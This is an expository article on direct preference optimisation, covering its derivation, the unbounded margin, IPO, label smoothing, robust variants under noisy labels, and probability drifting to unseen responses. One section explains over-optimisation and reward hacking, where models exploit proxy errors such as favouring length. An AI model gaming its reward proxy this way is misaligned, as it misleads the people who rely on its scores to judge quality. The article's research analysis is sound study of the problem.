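# How Direct Preference Optimisation's Unlimited Margin Can Destabilise Fine-Tuning and Invite Reward Hacking

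## What direct preference optimisation trains a model to do

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example is a preference pair, which is a prompt x with a preferred response y_w and a dispreferred response y_l, as judged by a person or another model. Training raises the probability that the model gives to y_w relative to y_l. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to fine-tune InstructGPT and GPT-4.

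DPO quickly became popular because it needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. However, training increases the margin between the two responses, and the loss sets no upper limit on that margin. A model can get worse while the loss and the other training metrics improve. Researchers disagree about why, and much of the disagreement is about what the loss rewards.

### The two-stage method

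RLHF starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning on good example answers. That model produces pairs of answers to many prompts, and people pick the better answer in each pair. The first stage then fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number r(x, y). People's choices come without numbers attached, so the fit needs an assumption about how hidden rewards give rise to choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

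$$\Pr(\text{people choose } y_w \text{ over } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The predicted split of choices depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the split is even. If they differ by 2, about 88% of choices go to the response with the higher reward, and if they differ by 5, about 99.3% do. Fitting the reward model means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the recorded pairs.

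The second stage trains the language model, π_θ, by reinforcement learning to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term favours responses with high scores. The second is the KL penalty, which is based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution over responses has moved from that of the reference model, π_ref. The reference model is frozen and is usually also the starting point for training. KL divergence is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over responses sampled from the trained model, and the coefficient β controls how heavily it is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without the penalty the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

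All this takes a lot of computing resources. The reinforcement-learning stage keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO keeps two, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

### From a reward to a loss on the model itself

The second stage has an exact solution on paper, and DPO exploits it. Fix any reward function r. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and after some rearrangement the thing to minimise is, up to a constant, the KL divergence between the trained model and one particular distribution:

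$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so π* is the optimum under the penalty. It gives each response the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by a normalising constant Z(x), which makes the probabilities sum to one. If one response has a reward 1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e², about 7, at β = 0.5, and by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, at β = 0.1. A larger β therefore keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

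The formula is useless as it stands, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The intractable term is still there, though now it depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so β log Z(x) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains is an expression for the probability of a human choice in terms of two models and nothing else. Putting the trainable model π_θ in the place of the unknown optimum, and maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices, gives the DPO loss:

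$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the reward model's loss from the first stage, with the implicit reward, β log(π_θ/π_ref), replacing the reward network's output. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal model, and every such family of reward functions has exactly one member of the implicit form, provided the reference model gives every response some probability.

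DPO and RLHF are equivalent only in their optimal solutions. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) restates that they share a solution when the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward function is the true optimum of its own loss. If one response always wins, the optimal difference in reward is infinite. Actual training uses a finite set of pairs and stops after a finite number of steps, so it may not meet these conditions. The DPO loss also has no separate KL term to monitor. The penalty is only implicit, through β and the reference model, and the loss uses the probabilities of two recorded responses, whereas RLHF averages the penalty over responses the model currently generates.

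### The margin and the log-ratio gap

Two quantities inside the loss are easy to confuse. The log-ratio gap, Δ, is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one, less the same difference under the reference model:

$$\Delta = \big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big] - \big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

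The gap measures how much the model has changed on a pair. Its unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms, and one nat is a factor of e, about 2.7, in probability. The margin is β times the gap and is the input to the sigmoid. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the margin is a prediction about how people would choose.

Since the loss for a pair is log(1 + e^(−margin)), it depends on β and the gap only through their product, a point that Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, makes much of. Very different amounts of change in the model can produce the same loss:

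| Margin | Predicted share choosing y_w | Loss | Gradient weight | Gap at β = 0.1 | Gap at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.5β | 0 nats | 0 nats |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.12β | 20 nats | 200 nats |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007β | 50 nats | 500 nats |

A gap of 20 nats means that the odds between the two responses have shifted by a factor of nearly 500 million. The change per token is much smaller, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time). Spread over two responses of 100 tokens each, 20 nats is a tenth of a nat per token. At β = 0.01, the same margin of 2 requires a gap of 200 nats, or one nat per token, which changes the typical token's probability by a factor of almost three. The loss is 0.127 in both cases. The gap also doesn't show whether the preferred response became more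 likely. It is 20 nats if the preferred response gains 10 and the other loses 10, but also if the preferred response loses 5 and the other loses 25.

The gradient of the loss shows how hard training pushes on each pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

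The bracket on the right gives the direction of the update, which pushes the preferred response up and the dispreferred one down. The factor βσ(−margin) is the weight. It starts at 0.5β, when the trained model still equals the reference model and every margin is zero. Pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round get a larger weight, up to a ceiling of β. The weight falls to about 0.12β at a margin of 2 and about 0.007β at a margin of 5. Rafailov and colleagues consider this decline important to the design, and report that a naive version of the method without the weight can make the language model degenerate. But the weight never reaches zero. At a margin of 10 it is about one eleven-thousandth of its starting value, and the update still pushes towards a larger margin.

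Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts, and said they hardly tuned β. Values near 0.1 remain common, according to *GAW-PO* (2026), a paper on weighting individual tokens in DPO.

Notation in this literature is inconsistent. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write τ for β and h_π for the log-ratio gap. Kruzhilov calls the gap itself the "margin" and uses τ for the gradient size below which training effectively stops. The original DPO paper gives the correct gradient in its main text, but its appendix reverses the sign inside the sigmoid, which would give the largest weight to the pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

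A more serious confusion is over whether a larger β means stronger or weaker optimisation. In the usual reading, which *GAW-PO* follows, β is the strength of the tie to the reference model, so a smaller β means more aggressive optimisation. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, instead treats a larger β as "stronger preference-optimization pressure", and *SP^2DPO* (2026), which assigns each pair its own β, likewise associates smaller values with tighter anchoring to the reference model. The derivation supports the usual reading at the optimum. The reversed reading has some basis in the gradient, because the initial weight is β/2 and a larger β therefore makes the first steps bigger at a given learning rate. Kruzhilov checked this on a 4-billion-parameter model and found that the size of the first gradient was proportional to β, to within about 2%, over a twentyfold range. A report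 that "higher β" helped or hurt is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which convention it uses and how long the model was trained.

### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

The concern that a model can score better while becoming worse predates DPO. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the standard description of this problem for the two-stage method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements to measure the effect would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising even after the gold score had peaked and begun to fall.

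That pattern is over-optimisation, in which further training improves the measured objective while true quality stalls or declines. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under reinforcement learning followed d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model and a and b are fitted constants. Over-optimisation was milder with larger proxies and with proxies trained on more comparisons. The KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have, but did not improve the gold score attainable at a given distance from the initial model. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

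They attribute the fall to optimisation moving the model away from the responses on which the proxy was accurate. If the longer answer is better in every labelled comparison, the proxy learns that length is good, and a model optimised against it will keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. In their other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

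The example also shows reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy for the intended goal by exploiting the proxy's errors. Reward hacking is one way of producing the pattern in the scores called over-optimisation, although many papers use the two terms interchangeably. A model can also over-optimise without exploiting anything, for example when training damages its grammar while the measured objective improves.

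DPO has no separate reward model to serve as the proxy, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, concede that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for DPO and its relatives. The implicit reward can be treated as the proxy instead. On the training pairs, this means the margin, which Pollanen also names as the optimised proxy. The target is human preference or, more often, the verdict of a judge model standing in for it. The 2024 paper uses the rate at which GPT-4 prefers the model's summaries to those in the dataset, in place of the gold score used by Gao and colleagues. Such a judge is itself a proxy, but a tolerable one. In the human study that accompanied the original DPO paper, GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of comparisons between DPO and reinforcement-learning summaries, and people agreed with each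 other on 65%.

The analogy is loose in one respect. Gao and colleagues froze their proxy before optimisation began, and the language model then produced responses that the proxy scored too highly. DPO's implicit reward is computed from the model's own probabilities, so it changes with every update, and the model is never scored on responses it generates during training. The concept of over-optimisation still applies to DPO, since one can plot the margin against the judge's verdict and see whether the verdict worsens as the margin rises. Showing reward hacking also requires evidence that the model has learned a particular shortcut from the preference data. Xiao and colleagues give response length and style as the typical shortcuts, for both implicit and explicit reward models. The original DPO paper, from 2023, left open how over-optimisation would appear in the new method and whether a slight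 late dip in its own dialogue results was already an example.

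## The view that the missing upper limit is the fault

An early explanation for over-optimisation in DPO is that the loss has no finite minimum on real preference data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that β restrains the model less as labels become more one-sided, and not at all once they are unanimous. Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the log-ratio gap a fixed target instead of pushing it up indefinitely.

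### An optimum at infinity

Take one preference pair, and suppose that a share p of people prefers y_w. If the data recorded many people's choices, the average loss on the pair at a margin m would be

$$-p\,\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

The derivative of this expression is σ(m) − p, so the loss is lowest where the predicted share equals the actual one:

$$m^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When 80% of labels favour y_w (p = 0.8), the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39. Beyond that, the loss rises because the 20% of labels that favour y_l add more to it than the others remove. The margin is β times the log-ratio gap, so the best gap is 13.9 nats at β = 0.1 and 1.39 nats at β = 1. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as intended. When every label favours y_w (p = 1), the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the best margin is infinite. The gap is then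 infinite too, and y_l has a probability of zero at the optimum, however large β is.

Preference data usually look unanimous, even though people rarely are. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that most data sets hold one label per pair, or a few at most. With a single label, the observed share is always 1 for one response or the other. If the true p is 0.8, four in five such pairs show unanimous support for the better response, and the fifth shows it for the worse one. Adding labels reduces this apparent unanimity only slowly. Three annotators would still all agree on about 52% of these pairs, and five on about 33%.

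Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper limit. They show that when the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO and RLHF both maximise the average log-odds of winning a comparison, minus the KL penalty. Raising the probability of winning from 50% to 80% increases the log-odds as much as raising it from 99% to about 99.75%. The KL penalty for putting all probability on one response is finite, so an unlimited reward always outweighs it.

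Fisch and colleagues prove a version of the result for whole data sets. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has its own parameter. Every global minimum of the DPO loss then has an infinite gap on every pair, for any β above zero. In their account, β can slow the approach to this solution but cannot change where training ends up. They think this setup is closer to practice than it looks, because a language model has billions of parameters and far fewer preference pairs. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) similarly argues that existing DPO methods fail to interpolate properly between the reference model and the measured preferences.

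### Why a separate reward model helps

RLHF's first stage minimises the same logistic loss as DPO on the same kind of labels, so its optimal rewards are infinite too. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute RLHF's apparent robustness to the regularisation used in practice, which stops reward models from reaching that optimum and keeps the rewards smaller than the labels alone would justify.

Suppose training leaves the reward model with a difference of 2 between two responses, although every recorded label favours the first. The optimum of the reinforcement-learning stage then has a finite gap of 20 nats at β = 0.1, or 2 nats at β = 1. The KL penalty can keep the gap finite because the reward difference is finite. DPO fits the reward and moves the language model in one step, so it loses the protection that an underfitted reward model provides.

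This is an argument from common practice, and the paper contains no experiment that isolates the effect. The argument also weakens the case against DPO, because if RLHF is safe because its reward model stops short of the optimum, DPO can stop short as well. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can curb the overfitting. The remaining difference is that RLHF lets one stop the reward fit early and still run the second stage to its own finite optimum, whereas in DPO a single decision about when to stop settles both.

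Fisch and colleagues reintroduced the reward model for this reason. They fit one to the preference data, then train the language model so that the difference in its implicit reward between two responses matches the difference in the reward model's scores. This gives every pair its own finite target. The method performed about as well as direct methods such as DPO on unbiased preference data and clearly better on biased data. If the missing limit did great damage everywhere, one would expect the method to have an advantage on the unbiased data too.

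### How IPO sets a finite target

IPO keeps the KL penalty and drops the log-odds. The new objective is the plain probability that people prefer the trained model's response to one drawn from μ, the distribution that produced the data:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[p(y \succ \mu)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The coefficient τ has the role that β has in RLHF. A separate letter is useful here because equal values of τ and β lead to very different gaps. Write g(y) for p(y ≻ μ), which lies between 0 and 1. This is the RLHF objective with g as the reward, so the RLHF optimum applies, and the optimal gap between two responses is

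$$\Delta^*(y,y') = \frac{g(y)-g(y')}{\tau}$$

The gap can never exceed 1/τ, whatever the labels.

If g were known, one could fit Δ to this target by least squares. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that recorded choices can be used instead. Let I be 1 if the annotator prefers y to y′ and 0 otherwise. Minimising the average of (Δ − I/τ)² has the same solution as fitting Δ to the original target. I/τ may differ from that target on any single pair, but the differences cancel on average because y and y′ are drawn independently from the same distribution and Δ is a term for y minus the corresponding term for y′.

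Each recorded pair then enters the loss twice, once as (y_w, y_l) with I = 1 and once in reverse order with I = 0. Reversing the order only changes the sign of Δ, so averaging the two squares gives

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(\Delta-\tfrac1\tau\big)^2+\Delta^2\Big]=\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2+\frac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

The last term is a constant, and what remains is the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\right]$$

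At τ = 0.1 the target is a gap of 5 nats. Training widens a smaller gap and narrows a larger one, with a gradient proportional to the distance from the target. DPO at β = 0.1 keeps widening the gap past 5 nats, where its margin is only 0.5 and its gradient weight is still three-quarters of its starting value.

The difference is clearest with only two responses. People always prefer y₁ to y₂, and both μ and the reference model give each response a probability of one half. Half the draws from μ match the response being scored and count as ties, so g(y₁) = 3/4 and g(y₂) = 1/4. IPO's optimal gap is therefore 1/(2τ), which gives y₁ a probability of σ(1/(2τ)). That is 0.51 at τ = 10, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1. Under DPO, the probability goes to 1 for every value of the coefficient.

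### The simulations

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues then trained both losses on sampled labels. Their model was a softmax over three responses, y_a, y_b and y_c, with one parameter for each. They ran the Adam optimiser for 18,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine labels, and repeated each run with 10 random seeds.

In the first data set, y_a beats y_b and y_c once each, and y_b beats y_c once. DPO drove the probability of y_a to 1 at every coefficient tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when τ was large. One can check this by solving for IPO's optimum directly. With a uniform reference model, y_a gets a probability of about 45% at τ = 1 and 96% at τ = 0.1.

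The other main claim by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues is that DPO's optimum gives zero probability to any response that loses at least one comparison and wins none, since lowering that response's parameter always lowers the loss. They expect such responses to be much more common in real data than responses that beat all others, because most possible responses appear rarely or only once.

The algebra supports the claim, but the experiment meant to illustrate it does not. As printed, the data set contains only two labels, y_a over y_b and y_b over y_a, and y_c appears in no comparison. The two DPO losses sum to log(1 + e^(−m)) + log(1 + e^m), which is lowest at m = 0, and neither depends on the parameter for y_c. From a uniform start, both DPO and IPO should therefore stay where they are, apart from slight jitter because a batch of nine cannot hold equal numbers of the two labels. The paper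 nevertheless reports that DPO completely ignores the reference model on these data. The preprint, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), lists the same two labels, so the problem was not introduced in the proceedings. The authors may have used a different data set from the one they printed, but without knowing which, we can't count the result as evidence.

A further example, with four responses and known preference probabilities, also fails a check. People prefer y₄ to each of the others 75% of the time. They prefer y₁ to y₂ 99% of the time, but to y₃ and y₄ only 25% of the time each. The paper reports that at τ = 0.1 IPO favours y₄ and DPO favours y₁, and attributes DPO's choice to the 99% preference. But if every pair is equally common, minimising the logistic loss ranks responses by the sum of their win rates against the others. That sum is 2.25 for y₄ and 1.49 for y₁, so DPO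 should favour y₄ too. The reported choice needs some other explanation, such as unequal sampling.

The remaining evidence, the two-response calculation and the first simulation, is sound. It shows what the DPO loss does with consistent labels when nothing stops the training.

### Label smoothing and wrong labels

DPO can also get a finite optimum by treating labels as uncertain. Label smoothing assumes that each label has a probability ε of being wrong and gives the reversed pair that much weight:

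$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

This is the average loss from the start of the section, with p replaced by 1 − ε. The loss on a pair with one label is therefore lowest at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 at ε = 0.1 and 4.6 at ε = 0.01. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) credits the method to Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper, who called it conservative DPO.

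The following table gives the optimal gap in nats for an isolated pair under each loss, with β and τ both at 0.1.

| Share of labels for y_w | DPO | DPO with label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 10.5 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 21.1 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 22.0 | 5.0 |

*Provably Robust DPO* emphasises that label smoothing biases the margin. If 80% of people prefer y_w and every label records the annotator's true preference, smoothing still cuts the optimal gap from 13.9 to 10.5 nats, and more data will not remove this bias. The paper instead proposes robust DPO (rDPO) for labels flipped at random at a known rate ε. rDPO subtracts the reversed pair's loss, which smoothing adds, and rescales the result so that, averaged over the random flips, the loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels.

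The gradient weights, each to be multiplied by β, show how differently these corrections work:

$$\text{DPO: }\sigma(-m)\qquad \text{smoothing: }\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon\qquad \text{rDPO: }\sigma(-m)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Under smoothing, the weight reaches zero at the finite optimum and changes sign beyond it, which pulls the margin back. Under rDPO, the weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), so a pair with a single label keeps pushing the margin up. If the missing upper limit were the main problem, smoothing should do better than plain DPO, and rDPO should do worse than both.

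Wrong labels are common enough for the choice to matter. *ROPO* (2024) cites many studies that put the noise in preference data at 20–40%, whether the annotators are people or language models. *RE-PO* lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, varying expertise and low-effort or adversarial feedback among the causes. Honest disagreement has the same effect, since wherever the true p is 0.8, a fifth of single labels will go against the majority.

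DPO has no way to discount a wrong label. When the model ranks a mislabelled pair correctly, the margin computed from the recorded label is negative, so the pair gets a large gradient weight. The more firmly the model has learned the true preference, the more strongly training on the wrong label counteracts it. If the model can fit that label, the optimum for the pair is an infinite margin in favour of the worse response.

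Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared these corrections on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. They took 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set, flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random, and trained for two epochs at β = 0.01 with three seeds. On 2,000 prompts, a separate reward model then compared each model's answers with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels, where a score of 50% means equal quality.

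| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |

Label smoothing, which has a finite optimal margin, did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate, even though it was given the true rate. rDPO, whose gradient never fades to zero as the margin grows, did best. This is the reverse of the order we would expect if the missing upper limit were the fault.

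The gradient weights may explain this result. At ε = 0.2, a pair with a margin of −1, where the model's ranking contradicts the label, gets 2.7 times the weight of a pair at +1 under DPO, 7.7 times under smoothing and 1.8 times under rDPO. Smoothing caps the margin, but it also concentrates training on the pairs whose labels contradict the model's ranking, which are disproportionately mislabelled. The result comes from one small model with one judge and randomly placed errors, so it may not hold for real annotator noise. It does show that a finite optimum can fail to help when wrong labels cause the damage.

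Luo and colleagues also tested their own method, which leaves a label at full weight if the model agrees with it and reduces the weight if the model clearly disagrees. It scored between 53.4% and 55.1% on flipped labels, even though the trusted pairs still train under the ordinary DPO loss, with no upper limit on the margin.

No such method can find every wrong label. Luo and colleagues prove that with one label per pair and a 50% chance that each label is flipped, even someone who knew the true margin d would misjudge whether a label was flipped with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). At a true preference of 80%, that is one time in five. To identify every flip among 20,000 pairs, the true margins would have to be around 10, which means near-certain agreement among people. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues are right that, for ordinary preferences, we can't tell from a single label whether it reflects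 a clear preference, a narrow majority or a mistake, and the DPO optimum treats all three as certain.

### How much depends on reaching the optimum

The optimum is infinite only if the model can separate the data, meaning that some setting of its parameters ranks every pair as labelled. If y_a beats y_b, y_b beats y_c and y_c beats y_a, no ranking satisfies all the labels, and DPO's optimum is finite. With a uniform reference model, it gives the three responses equal probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention this cycle but simulate the consistent ordering. Language models can plausibly separate their data, since the same response rarely appears in several pairs and the parameters greatly outnumber the labels. Actual training runs may still not reach full separation. After two epochs, the method of Luo and colleagues still flagged 11–13% of the correctly labelled pairs as ones the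 model clearly ranked the wrong way, though the method had also reduced the pressure to fit them.

Separable data matter only if training goes on long enough. Under plain gradient descent on an isolated pair, the margin grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so getting from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching 5. Adam slows down much less, because it rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient. In the three-response simulation, 18,000 steps of up to about 0.01 could move a parameter by as much as 180. Fine-tuning a language model usually ends much earlier, so it matters less that β cannot change where training would eventually lead. At whatever margin a run stops, the gap is ten times smaller at β = 1 than at β = 0.1.

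Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse training that stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Their guarantee covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method whose loss becomes flat once the margin reaches 1. If the two kinds of example are well separated and there are enough of them, the model ranks almost all new pairs correctly until label noise gets close to 50%. The guarantee has the same form whether the loss rewards ever-larger margins or has a finite target, because training in this phase depends mainly on the loss's slope near a margin of zero. The theorem assumes responses of a single token and measures only ranking, so a model could satisfy it and still write badly.

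In *Continued musing on DPO*, Cho, a machine-learning researcher, doubts that the stated objective explains DPO's results at all. He suspects that its success owes more to luck, randomness and the tuning of settings, including early stopping, but he offers this as a nagging feeling and ran no experiment. He also observes that an upper limit of zero on the margin would stop training before it began. A model that starts as a copy of the reference model has a margin of zero on every pair, so a loss that was flat from zero upwards would give it nothing to learn from. DPO's whole learning signal is the push beyond zero, and the dispute is about how far that push should extend.

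Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues did not test language models. They say their minimal experiments prove that IPO is better suited to sampled preferences, which is too strong, and they leave testing IPO on language models to later work. Their experiments used only three responses, which is very different from a language model. With three responses, driving a loser's probability to zero removes a third of a uniform model's output. A particular answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ before training starts, so nobody would notice if it fell to zero. An ever-growing gap can therefore do visible harm to a language model only by changing the probabilities of other responses, including ones that no annotator compared.

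## The view that the data leave most responses undetermined

A second explanation for the loss of quality is that the data don't determine the probabilities of responses that no annotator compared. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses in each recorded pair. It doesn't determine how much probability the model gives to the pair as a whole, or how the model distributes the rest among other responses. A model can therefore fit every comparison and still produce mostly answers that nobody has judged.

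### Many models with the same loss

Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, and training leaves the preferred one at 40% and the other at 10%. The gap between their log-probabilities is log 4, or 1.39 nats. A model that gives them 0.4% and 0.1% has the same gap and the same loss, but it produces other responses 99.5% of the time.

In their 2024 paper on over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues generalise this point with a matrix, Q, that has one row for each preference pair and one column for each possible combination of prompt and response. Each row has +1 in the preferred response's column, −1 in the dispreferred response's column and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying Q by the vector of values log π_θ − log π_ref gives the log-ratio gap for each preference pair, and the loss depends on the model only through these gaps.

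The summarisation data set has 92,000 pairs, so Q has 92,000 rows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token responses to a single prompt. The rank of Q can't exceed its number of rows, so almost all the independent ways of changing the log-probabilities lie in its null space and leave every gap unchanged. The probabilities for each prompt must still sum to one, but responses that appear in no pair can absorb the difference.

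The smallest example has one prompt, three responses and two contradictory labels, y₁ over y₂ and y₂ over y₁. The loss is lowest when the gap between y₁ and y₂ is zero, so if the reference model gives those two equal probability, any model that also does so reaches the minimum. Rafailov and colleagues list (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) among the solutions. The second is strictly a limit, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, but (0.005, 0.005, 0.99) reaches the minimum exactly. A model that almost always answers with y₃, which no annotator has seen, can therefore have the same loss as a model that never gives that answer.

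This can happen even when the labels don't conflict. With only the first label, adding the same amount to the log-probabilities of y₁ and y₂ would still leave the gap, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

However, the argument only shows which outcomes the loss permits. In a model with one parameter per response, like the one Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues simulated, the gradient on a pair changes only the parameters of the two recorded responses, so the ratios between the probabilities of all the others stay the same. Training can favour one unseen response over another only if responses share parameters, as they do in any neural network.

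### The toy tree

To see how a network behaves when the data leave most responses undetermined, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a problem where they could track every possible output. The network chooses one of three actions three times in a row, which gives 27 possible sequences. They first trained it to imitate three of these, 0-0-0, 1-1-0 and 2-2-2, and then trained it on one preference pair, with 1-1-0 preferred to 0-0-0. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

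All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the preference pair, usually to just a few of them. The probability of the two sequences in the pair could shrink greatly. The pattern was similar at all three values of β. DPO's results were noisy, and in some runs the preferred sequence kept much of its probability. Rafailov and colleagues take this variation as a sign that the loss has many solutions.

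IPO fails here even though it aims for a finite gap. Its squared loss also depends on the model only through the gaps, so setting a target for the gap doesn't restrict the other sequences. Limiting the gap is therefore a separate problem from controlling unseen responses. The experiment deliberately exaggerates the problem of unseen responses by using a single pair, which is far less data than anyone would use in practice.

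They also suggest why a small β could make matters worse. In their token-level account, the model's probabilities imply a value for every unfinished response:

$$V = \beta \log \sum_{t} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{v_t}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here t ranges over the possible next tokens, and v_t is the implied value of continuing with t, including any reward for that step. With a large β, V is close to the reference model's average of these values, and with a small β it approaches their maximum. Suppose tokens worth 0 have 99% of the reference probability, and an unseen token that the model wrongly values at 1 has the other 1%. Then V is 0.017 at β = 1 but 0.54 at β = 0.1, so one rare, overrated token can dominate the estimate. Rafailov and colleagues offer this as an interpretation of their results and do not test it separately.

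In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) use the DPO loss to bound the trained model's accuracy, which is the share of comparisons in which training has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other's. This accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.005 lowers accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. The bound also holds for new comparisons from the same distribution as the data. Wills and colleagues point out that both responses can lose probability while this accuracy rises, so a rise doesn't establish that the model's own answers have improved.

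### Coverage

How much the unseen responses matter depends on coverage, meaning how well the responses in the data represent those that the trained model may come to produce. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure it with a coefficient from the theory of offline reinforcement learning, which studies learning from a fixed data set:

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

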